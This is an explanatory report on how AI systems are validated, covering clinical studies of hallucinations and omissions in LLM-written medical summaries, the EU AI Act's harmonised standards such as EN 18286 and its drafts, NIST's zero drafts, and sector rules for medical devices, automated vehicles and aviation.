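# Validating AI systems: standards, testing practice and the prediction of failures

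## What it means to validate an AI system

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it will do what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A hospital faces this task before it lets software draft letters about patients, as does a carmaker before it sells a car that steers itself. Regulators, insurers and courts later ask whether the maker or the buyer had good grounds for trusting the system. No common standard yet specifies what kind of evidence is needed or how much is enough.

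Most of the difficulty in validating AI comes from learned systems. Engineers build these by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the program performs well on examples, rather than by writing rules for the behaviour they want. The best-known type is the large language model, which is trained on enormous amounts of text and generates new text. Nobody can tell how such a model will behave by reading its code, so confidence has to come from tests and observation, which cover only some of the situations the system may meet. The question behind all the practical work is therefore whether anyone can predict these systems' failures well enough to hold someone accountable for them.

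### The basic terms

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it serves its intended purpose in the conditions of use. Suppose a hospital orders a program that shortens any patient record to one page. Counting the pages verifies the program, but validating it requires finding out whether the next doctor can safely treat the patient from that page. According to the *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the practical difference is that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation that will run the system. The outline treats both as types of evaluation. Methods of evaluation include interviews with users and testing, in the strict sense of a specified and repeatable measurement.

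The definitions are still changing, so two suppliers who both report that they "validated" a model may have done quite different things. NIST took its wording for the two terms from an earlier edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has replaced that edition and modified some of its definitions. In August 2026, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for planning evaluations, and was still inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

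A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, such as inventing a diagnosis or missing a pedestrian at night. Operating conditions are the users, inputs, settings and limits within which the maker intends a system to work. For example, a maker might intend a system for English-language records of adult inpatients, with a physician reading every draft.

Buyers easily confuse two types of standard. A performance standard sets a measurable result and a way to test for it. For example, a rule might limit how far a car may travel after the driver brakes at a given speed. *Circular No. A-119*, the US government's policy on its agencies' use of standards, tells agencies to prefer this type where feasible because it leaves makers free to choose their methods. A process standard governs how an organisation works and sets no result for the product. It might require a company to keep a register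 of risks and review it every year, whatever the error rate of its software. Europe's first standard for its AI Act is a process standard.

In conformity assessment, a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets specified requirements, for example when a laboratory tests a toy for lead before it goes on sale. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, also covers the assessment of processes, services, people and organisations. A genuine certificate can therefore concern a company's management and have no bearing on how often its product fails.

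### How a bicycle helmet earns its certificate

The whole validation procedure for an ordinary product fits on a few pages. US law requires that a bicycle helmet reduce the force of a blow to the head, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* explains how a maker shows that a helmet does so. The maker takes at least eight helmets of each size of a model. Two stay at room temperature, two go into the cold (about −15 °C), two into the heat (about 50 °C) and two under water, for at least four hours. A technician then straps each helmet to a dummy head containing an accelerometer and drops it onto anvils shaped like pavement and kerbs. The drop onto the flat anvil is from about two metres.

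A helmet model fails if any sample shows a peak acceleration above 300 g, or 300 times that of gravity. If the model passes this and the other tests, the maker attaches a label certifying compliance, with a name, an address and the production lot. The maker keeps the test records for three years after certifying the last helmet of the lot and must produce them within 48 hours if the Commission asks.

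Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a helmet fails if the Commission can induce a failure under any permitted combination of impact site, anvil, order of impacts and conditioning, with or without attachments. This list of conditions is short and covers everything that may vary, so an inspector can look for the worst case. The regulators did the validating when they wrote the rule, by deciding that a two-metre drop and a limit of 300 g represent a fall on the road well enough. Since then, makers have only had to verify that their helmets meet the rule.

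### Where the chain breaks for a learned system

Suppose that the product is an assistant that reads a hospital record and drafts a summary for the patient's next doctor. The process from requirement to certificate fails at the first step, because nobody has written down what a good summary contains, which depends on the patient. *OmitEHR* (2026), a tool that looks for missing information in such summaries, derives the requirement from past examples. A language model compares the source notes with the summaries that clinicians wrote from them and labels each sentence as included or left out. A second model then learns from these labels what clinicians consider worth including. The approach is sensible, but the resulting specification reflects clinicians' habits, including bad ones.

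A written rule such as "be accurate" does not help much in validating an AI system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a summary that changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy". The summary is fluent and nearly right, but it presents a tentative observation as an established condition. NIST acknowledges more generally that some requirements for AI systems cannot be turned into testable criteria.

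The range of possible inputs also makes AI systems hard to validate. A helmet inspector has a handful of variables to combine, but no one can list every patient record, let alone every question a doctor might type. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe ChatEHR, a system at Stanford that gives language models access to a patient's full record. For fixed tasks, they built a reference set of cases with answers that clinicians had checked. No set of benchmarks anticipates every later use of open-ended chat, so for that they analysed logs and user feedback after launch instead.

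Mukundan and colleagues argue that sampling inputs is not an adequate substitute for listing them, because future conversations need not follow the probability distribution used for sampling. What a user types next depends on the user's choices, the interface and the model's own replies. An average benchmark score therefore cannot be defended as a guarantee. They think a guarantee may be possible for a bounded workflow, and they want regulators to require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. This seems right, and it explains why operating conditions matter so much more for a learned system than for a helmet, since nobody can list the learned system's inputs and the operating conditions have to serve instead.

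Those limits should include the model version, because small changes can have large effects. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check AI-written notes of primary-care consultations sentence by sentence, for several versions of the software. One version extracted the facts from the transcript before writing the note. In 25 notes from each version, major hallucinations (invented content that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment) rose from 4 in an earlier version to 25 in this one, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. A separate change to the wording of the instructions cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1. The counts are small, but a certificate for any one of these versions would have been little evidence that the next was safe. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues rerun the reference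 set for each fixed task whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying model.

Lastly, the developer of a general-purpose model, unlike a helmet maker, does not know what customers will use the product for. Stanford's staff have used such models to screen patients for transfer and to monitor for infections after surgery, and 1,075 trained users held 23,000 chat sessions in the first three months after launch. According to NIST, the developer understands the model but rarely sees how resellers and end users apply it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. Validation needs both kinds of knowledge, and often no single party has both.

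These problems affect some AI systems more than others. A hospital restores much of the validation chain when it confines a model to one fixed task, freezes the version and builds a reference set. Very little of that chain remains for an open-ended chat system used in the same hospital.

### Kind, rate and case

"Predicting failure" can mean foreseeing which failure modes exist (the kind), how often each occurs (the rate), or which particular input will cause a failure (the case). A trial at a Stanford hospital shows how much these differ. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes how, for ten weeks in 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received AI-written drafts of their patients' discharge summaries every morning and reported the errors they found.

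The researchers asked about kinds of error known in advance, namely omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations. Other teams use similar lists. *CARE* (2026), a tool that flags suspect sentences in medical summaries, concentrates on omissions and hallucinations. Such categories can always be divided further, as Asgari and colleagues did when they split hallucinations into fabrications, negations, errors of context and errors about causes. A list can also have gaps. A reviewer checking only for pure inventions and omissions might miss the change from "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy", which is neither.

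An error rate is meaningful only together with its unit, the counting method and the conditions of measurement. The physicians' feedback on 100 drafts showed omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. At the same institution, Shah and colleagues estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary in ChatEHR's chat window. Their automated method split each summary into single claims and checked each against the record, which may catch much that a busy physician misses, but the tool and the tasks were also different. Asgari and colleagues report hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, which is about two such sentences for every five of their 450 notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of this type, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates.

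A physician who knows that a quarter of drafts omit something still does not know whether a particular draft does. Even with the draft in front of them, experts may disagree about how serious an omission is. One draft in the Stanford trial correctly recorded that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and that the oral drug was a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. The physician thought the draft likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk.

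Some researchers try to predict the outcome of each case. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, trained a simple model to estimate, before a clinical AI assistant answers, whether the clinician will reject the answer. Over four and a half months, the model achieved an AUROC of 0.719, which is the chance that it ranks a query whose answer was rejected above one whose answer was accepted. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Such predictions can help decide where to add a safeguard, but they are far too weak to certify any single answer. The model also predicts thumbs-down clicks, which are not the same as errors, because clinicians can reject a correct answer for its style or accept a wrong one. Clinicians rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions.

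### What an accountability rule needs

Which of the three matters depends on what the rule demands. Some rules require makers to design against reasonably foreseeable harms, meaning harms that a careful person in the maker's position should have anticipated. For such a rule, it is largely enough to know what kinds of failure to expect. Any maker of a summarising assistant today knows that it will sometimes leave out something important, so the maker could not claim that the antibiotic draft was unforeseeable, even without knowing how often such omissions would happen or which patient would be affected.

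If a regulator sets a pass mark of, say, at most one major omission per hundred summaries, both sides need to know the rate of such omissions in conditions close enough to those of actual use. An insurer needs the same figure to set a premium. Knowing that omissions occur doesn't provide that rate, and neither does a detector that catches some of them, unless someone has measured how many it misses.

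The most demanding duty a law could impose is to stop each harmful output before it reaches a patient. This requires predicting which outputs will be harmful, which nobody can yet do reliably for medical summaries, so the law would in effect require a person to check every draft. The alternative is strict liability, which makes someone pay for the harm whether or not they could have foreseen it. Prediction would then help estimate the cost of liability but would hardly affect who is held responsible.

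The Commission's helmet rule, by comparison, holds makers to a result under the worst permitted conditions and has never required anyone to predict an individual case. Every helmet must carry a warning that it cannot protect against all impacts. Accountability has long worked with partial prediction, provided that rules require only what can be predicted.

### The steps in order

1. State the intended use, the operating conditions and the person or body that answers for the result.
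2. Find the standards and laws that apply; some industries have binding rules.
3. List the failure modes, with the harm that each could do.
4. Design tests for them and run the tests on the version that people will use.
5. Put an upper limit on the rate of failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing.
6. Forecast failures on tasks and models that the tests did not cover.
7. Check that the results hold in use, and test again after every update.
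8. Assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for the stated use, and have independent reviewers judge it.
9. Decide what to permit, what to require by law and whom to hold accountable.

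## Which standards exist and what they leave open

A company that has to validate an AI system in December 2026 can follow a European standard with legal force, several European drafts, and various international and American documents. These cover how to organise the work, how to look for risks and what to record, but none sets a maximum error rate.

### How EN 18286 acquired legal force

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. A provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, as EU product law has done since 1985.

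The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, private standards organisations write it, and Commission officials check the result against the law. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following it is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

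EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete this procedure for the AI Act. The Commission sent a first request in 2023, before the Act was final, and a revised one in June 2025. CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations that accepted the request, already had a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The committee's draft of EN 18286 was open for public comment from October 2025 to January 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country may comment at this stage, called the enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards body.

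A formal vote followed and closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists the adoption date as 12 July. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The process took about a year from enquiry to citation.

EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's publication announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, mentions no other article. Articles 9 to 15 deal with the AI system itself, including its risks, data, logs, human oversight and accuracy, and other standards are to cover them. A provider that fully follows EN 18286 therefore gains no presumption that its product meets the Act's accuracy requirements.

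Even for Article 17, the presumption may not apply, because the European Commission's 2025 request describes it as a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. Anyone relying on it should read the terms of the decision that cites the standard, along with the standard's Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to the law.

### What the standard requires of a provider

In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with all the requirements that the AI Act places on providers. The draft has clauses on identifying the rules that apply, assigning responsibilities, keeping documents, controlling suppliers and changes, monitoring the system after release, and reporting serious incidents. Verification and validation take up about one page out of more than fifty.

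An auditor can use such a standard to check that a maker of hospital software has a procedure for validating its summaries and follows it. The audit won't measure how many summaries omit a drug allergy. It does help with accountability after something goes wrong, because the records should show who approved the release and on what evidence. If those records are missing, an authority can prove this without knowing how the model works.

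### The drafts on risk and logging

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, comes closer to the substance of validation ("pr" marks a provisional European standard). CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), sent out for enquiry in May 2026, treats risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to the company itself, which fill many corporate risk registers.

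Suppose a provider applies the draft to the hospital assistant that summarises patient records. The provider first sets criteria for acceptable risk and states the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then lists hazards, such as an allergy missing from the summary, and traces how each could lead to harm. In this case, the next doctor could prescribe the drug without seeing the allergy, and the patient could have a reaction. The provider estimates the probability and severity of that harm and compares them with its criteria. If the risk is too high, it adds a control, perhaps a separate program that copies the allergy field word for word. It then evaluates the remaining risk, for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and continues to collect information after release. The draft also has a chapter on testing, with sections on test plans and real-world trials.

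The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no acceptable levels. One provider might tolerate a missing allergy in one summary per thousand and another in one per hundred thousand, and both could conform if they justified their criteria. An annex deals with the evidence behind the criteria. Providers must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, but this constrains them only where one exists. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries vary so widely that a provider could find support for almost any figure.

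Logging is easier to standardise. The draft standard prEN 18229-1, Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. How much the provider must do depends on the hazards. If a harm could be irreversible, for instance, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace it to its source. An authority should be able to determine from the logs whether the system was the version on the market and was running within its intended purpose.

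An inspector can check most of this directly. Logs can show which version of the system wrote a harmful summary and whether the hospital was using the system outside its operating conditions, though they do not predict failures. Those facts often determine whether the provider or the hospital is held responsible for the harm.

### Accuracy and robustness

Accuracy and robustness, the two subjects most likely to need a pass mark, are the furthest behind. Until this year, one planned standard, prEN 18229-2, covered both. The Serbian standards institute's record of it, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows a comment period closing on 6 January 2026. The committee has since moved accuracy to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page of an EU-funded project on standards, now lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness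 framework*, an entry in the German standards body's project register, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on Part 4 and lists no draft. The register's entry for Part 5 gives the same start date and also lists no draft. Part 3, on human oversight, is further along, and its German public enquiry ran until 7 October.

The old number, prEN 18229-2, is still in use. DIN's entry for Part 2 is titled "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract is about transparency. Non-binding guidance on accuracy from AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, also refers to prEN 18229-2. The guidance is meant for use until the harmonised standards arrive. Anyone who finds that number in a contract or a tender should ask which subject the parties meant.

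The rearrangement will not remove the underlying difficulty. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the AI Act, argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should remain stable, against which disturbances and in what environment. A car's camera may have to keep detecting pedestrians in heavy rain, while a summarising assistant may have to preserve a diagnosis when a nurse uses unusual abbreviations. No single test covers both. In its request, the Commission recognises that providers need a range of technical options, but at the time of the paper the planned standards were still too general to offer one. The paper proposes layered standards, so that the details of a particular use can determine the tests.

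This objection to general standards is convincing, and it also applies to accuracy. An error rate of 1% might be excellent for a program that sorts post but intolerable for one that detects pedestrians. A European standard for every sector can define terms and require providers to justify their measures, but only a standard for a particular use can set a useful limit. The drafts on accuracy, logging and transparency are all meant for every sector.

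### Missed deadlines and the postponement of the law

JTC 21 was late long before it rearranged the series. The logging draft was due out for enquiry by 12 February 2025 but went out on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months late. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. A draft would skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. The committee's new calendar also set strict time limits for resolving comments.

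These measures are open to two objections. The first is that working groups normally negotiate a text among themselves, but here they comment on one that a small group has completed. CEN and CENELEC answer that the working groups still see each draft, that the public enquiry remains open to everyone and that the measures are temporary. Their answer does not address the second objection, which is that when a draft skips the formal vote, the committee will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a hospital reported a fault during the enquiry, suppliers could still rely on the faulty text until a revision appeared. EN 18286 went through a formal vote, so the second objection applies to the standards that follow it.

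The European Union has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the delayed standards as a reason, together with delays in setting up national supervision and conformity assessment. According to the preamble, these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to an online edition of its text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the duties for many high-risk systems would have begun. For stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, the duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they start in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

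Even the new dates leave little time. CEN's catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. If the Commission then takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have about three months to adapt before December. The outlook for the accuracy standard seems worse. If it takes a year from enquiry to citation, as EN 18286 did, a draft would have to go out for enquiry this month to be cited in time. Skipping the formal vote would save some time, but the duties will begin even if the standard isn't ready.

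### Secrecy in the drafting

Knowing who writes the standards matters more when they are written in haste, but outsiders cannot find out. All ongoing projects are confidential, according to ETUC's newsletter of November 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts work for and which clients the consultants among them represent, and to have access to minutes and working documents. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the process.

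The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter to the Commission's president that the court had not decided whether the same interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

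The Commission had already told the group that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that standard-setting is a private, consensus-based activity. It can check the procedure and whether the result fits the law, but it cannot interfere in the technical content.

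Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision, credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and with meaningfully reviewing each standard before approval. It also lists suggestions for how the Commission could get those bodies to open up their procedures. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced this request on 27 November. The suggestions are not binding on the Commission or on CEN and CENELEC.

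The secrecy matters to anyone who has to judge whether a system is good enough. For example, the risk management draft sets no acceptable risk levels, and an outsider cannot tell whether the committee lacked the evidence to set them or members with products to sell opposed them.

### The international and American documents

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies that make or use AI can apply it. It requires them to set objectives, assess risks and the effects of their systems on people, choose controls and review the results. An independent body can certify that a company does so. EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that meets one standard can extend its management system to meet the other. Under ISO/IEC 42001, however, a company pursues objectives that it has largely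 set itself, while EN 18286 is built around legal duties. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not carry the European presumption of conformity.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, gives an overview of how to apply established software-testing practice to these systems. Planned parts cover red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and generative AI. The series gives testers a shared vocabulary and a choice of techniques, but whoever orders the test decides what result counts as a pass.

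In the United States, NIST is trying to speed up standard-setting by doing the early work itself. In March 2025 it started a pilot project to produce "zero drafts", proposals detailed enough for a private standards organisation to take over. NIST chooses a topic after public consultation, issues a concept paper, revises a draft in response to comments and submits it to a standards organisation, whose members may still change it. NIST hopes this will help them reach consensus sooner and bring in people who do not usually sit on standards committees. The comments it receives become part of the public record, whereas the work in JTC 21 is confidential.

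By July 2026, the full text of one of the two pilot drafts, on public documentation for models and datasets, was public, with comments due by 16 September. The other, on testing and validation, was still an outline. NIST plans to make it a general framework in which organisations define their own requirements, without focusing on particular methods. Separate voluntary guidance, such as NIST AI 800-2, gives more practical advice on running tests.

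### What to work to now

| Document | Position in December 2026 | What it fixes | Pass mark for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 | A provider's quality management, from design to incident reports | None |
| prEN 18228 | Draft; went to enquiry in May 2026 | Steps for finding, estimating and reducing risks to people | None; the provider sets the criteria |
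| prEN 18229-1 | Draft; went to enquiry in May 2026 | Events to log and how long to keep the logs | None for accuracy; inspectors can check the logs |
| prEN 18229-4 and -5 | Projects begun in August 2026; no draft listed | Accuracy and robustness | Open until a draft appears |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Available since 2023 | An organisation's management of AI | None |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Part 2 available since 2025 | Concepts and techniques for testing | None |
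| NIST zero draft on testing | Outline, as of July 2026 | A general framework for planning evaluations | None; the organisation sets the requirements |
| NIST zero draft on documentation | Public draft of July 2026 | What to disclose about models and datasets | None |

A provider that plans to sell a high-risk system in the EU should start with EN 18286, because its text is final and the Commission has cited it. The provider can already use the risk management draft as a working method, but should record which version it followed because the draft may change without notice. The provider has to write its own accuracy criteria for a stated use and be ready to defend them. A company outside the EU may prefer ISO/IEC 42001, especially if its customers ask for a certificate.

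Whichever certificate a supplier holds, a hospital should also ask for its acceptance criteria, its test results and the version it tested.

### Whether to standardise now or wait

NIST reports that the people it consults want AI standards quickly, both to meet urgent needs and to keep rules from diverging between countries or sectors. They also want the standards to be rigorous, and NIST describes speed and rigour as especially hard to achieve together.

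The argument for waiting is that the methods are immature and a harmonised standard is hard to undo. After the Commission cites a standard, it can restrict or withdraw the citation if the European Parliament or a member state objects. Until it does, any provider whose system passes the test benefits from the presumption of conformity. If the test is poor, poor systems get this legal protection too, and a company with a better test has little commercial reason to use it. Researchers still count hallucinations in different ways, so a committee that set a limit today would have to choose a method before anyone had established which one best reflects harm to patients.

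But the Act still has to be applied without standards, and if none explains what "appropriate accuracy" means, every provider has to guess and each national authority may interpret it differently. Spain has already written its own guides. The EU responded to the delay in standards by postponing the duties, so people whose job applications go through a high-risk system will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections. Waiting also does not improve the methods by itself. As long as each research group counts errors in its own way, the results cannot be combined into evidence for a sound limit.

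The second argument is stronger for some parts of a standard than for others. Terms, logs and rules for reporting results are ready now. Requiring disclosure of the measurement method behind every error rate would not commit anyone to a bad test, and it would produce the comparable figures needed to set a pass mark later. Limits on error rates would be premature for open-ended chat, but they could come next for narrow uses, such as allergies in discharge summaries, where clinicians can agree on what counts as an error.

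Europe's decision to begin with quality management is defensible on these grounds, but the legal timetable does not allow time for the standards that come next. From December 2027, authorities will have to decide whether a high-risk system was accurate enough. If the accuracy standard is still missing, they will have to start from the provider's own criteria.

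## How medicine, road vehicles, aviation and banking validate AI

Regulators of medical devices, cars, aircraft and banks required evidence of validation long before the AI Act, and all four have begun to adapt their rules to machine learning. These rules can be more specific than a standard for every sector because each covers one type of product. They also rely on conditions that general-purpose models seldom meet.

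### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices above the lowest risk level before their makers may sell them, including software that diagnoses or monitors patients. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application, but the maker of a learned system may want to retrain it several times a year. Since 2022, US law has therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In this plan, the maker states which changes it may make later and how it will test each one. As Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains, the maker can then make those changes without separate authorisations.

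The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, give the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and assess their effects.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper described software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. To reduce false alarms, the maker might commit to a plan to retrain the software on recordings from more hospitals and test it on a separate set of recordings. It would release the new version only if false alarms fell and the software still caught at least as many real emergencies. A version that met these criteria could go straight to hospitals. But if the maker wanted to advertise that the software could also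 warn of instability fifteen minutes ahead, it would have to go back to the FDA, because the plan didn't cover that new claim.

The maker thus commits itself to a pass mark before it knows the result, and the FDA can reject a weak one. Under Europe's AI Act, by contrast, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems can release them without an outsider agreeing to their criteria. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, but a maker that departs from its approved plan loses the plan's benefit. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

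If a plan's test recordings come from hospitals unlike those that use the software, a new version can pass the tests and still perform worse in patient care. One sepsis alert has already performed far worse in hospitals than its developer reported.

### Road vehicles

Car makers have long had a standard for faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, because the design cannot cope with the situation or a driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way.

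In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

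ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers confirm by testing that the car copes | Engineers change the design or exclude the situation from the operating conditions |
| **Unknown** | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | Engineers have to search for these scenarios |

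Engineers aim to make both hazardous areas as small as possible. They look for unknown hazards by analysing the limits of the sensors, driving on public roads and varying conditions in a simulator. Once they find one, they can redesign the system or restrict when it operates, for instance by excluding heavy rain. They then test again, because a fix can create new hazards. The maker decides how much remaining risk is acceptable and has to justify the decision. Test driving alone is not enough, because proving a car safer than a human driver would take an impractical number of miles.

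In this scheme, a hazard is "unknown" if the team has not considered it. A pedestrian in the middle of the block was an unknown hazard for Uber's software, although any driver could have told the engineers about it. Classifying a hazard as unknown should therefore not help a maker argue that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first issued in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, so that a team does not overlook one. An independent assessor must review the case. After launch, the maker tracks measurements that would reveal a false assumption in the safety case, and it must reconsider the case when it changes the vehicle. UL 4600 prescribes no particular technology, number of test miles or maximum crash rate.

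The United Nations rules on automated driving follow the same approach. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted on identical rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A UN official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. Until then, a manufacturer that wants EU approval for a fully automated vehicle follows the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as amended.

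Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN rules also cover cars that drive themselves in some situations, such as on motorways, and hand control back to a person in others. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, describes the evidence makers must provide. They must define the operating conditions, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. They combine track tests, road tests and simulation, and must show that the simulator's results are credible. After launch, they report safety-relevant events to the authorities, and the car stores data for investigators.

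According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules give no figure for this. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance asking manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply that level of safety. The proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), notes that some manufacturers may compare the car with a reference driver while others set rules for its behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore judge the same near miss differently and both comply with the regulation.

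A flexible requirement has advantages, because a maker could tune a car to pass any fixed set of track tests, and no fixed set would represent all roads. But it relies heavily on the approval authority having staff who can find the weak point in a long safety case. The United States will find the approach hard to adopt, because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Sidley predicted in March that the country would almost certainly not write the UN text into its own rules.

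A separate UN regulation, No. 156, governs software updates. The maker must track which software each vehicle runs and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the maker must return to the authority before releasing the update.

### Aviation

For large aeroplanes, regulators require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than about one per billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate this probability for mechanical and electronic parts from known failure rates. They have no comparable method for software, so regulators accept evidence of disciplined development instead. Engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and account for any code that they can't trace to a requirement.

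A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from examples, doesn't allow this, because no line of its code corresponds to "recognise the runway". *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a review by the standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, examined whether the existing standards suit machine learning. It found them inadequate for safety-critical systems, as Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

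Since 2019, the two bodies have worked on a replacement standard for use with learned systems, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. In August 2025, slides from SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. Its supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027, so the first applicants will have to interpret the text without them.

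In the meantime, applicants in Europe can use non-binding guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a concept paper on machine learning whose second issue dates from March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a first proposal for formal rules on trustworthy AI.

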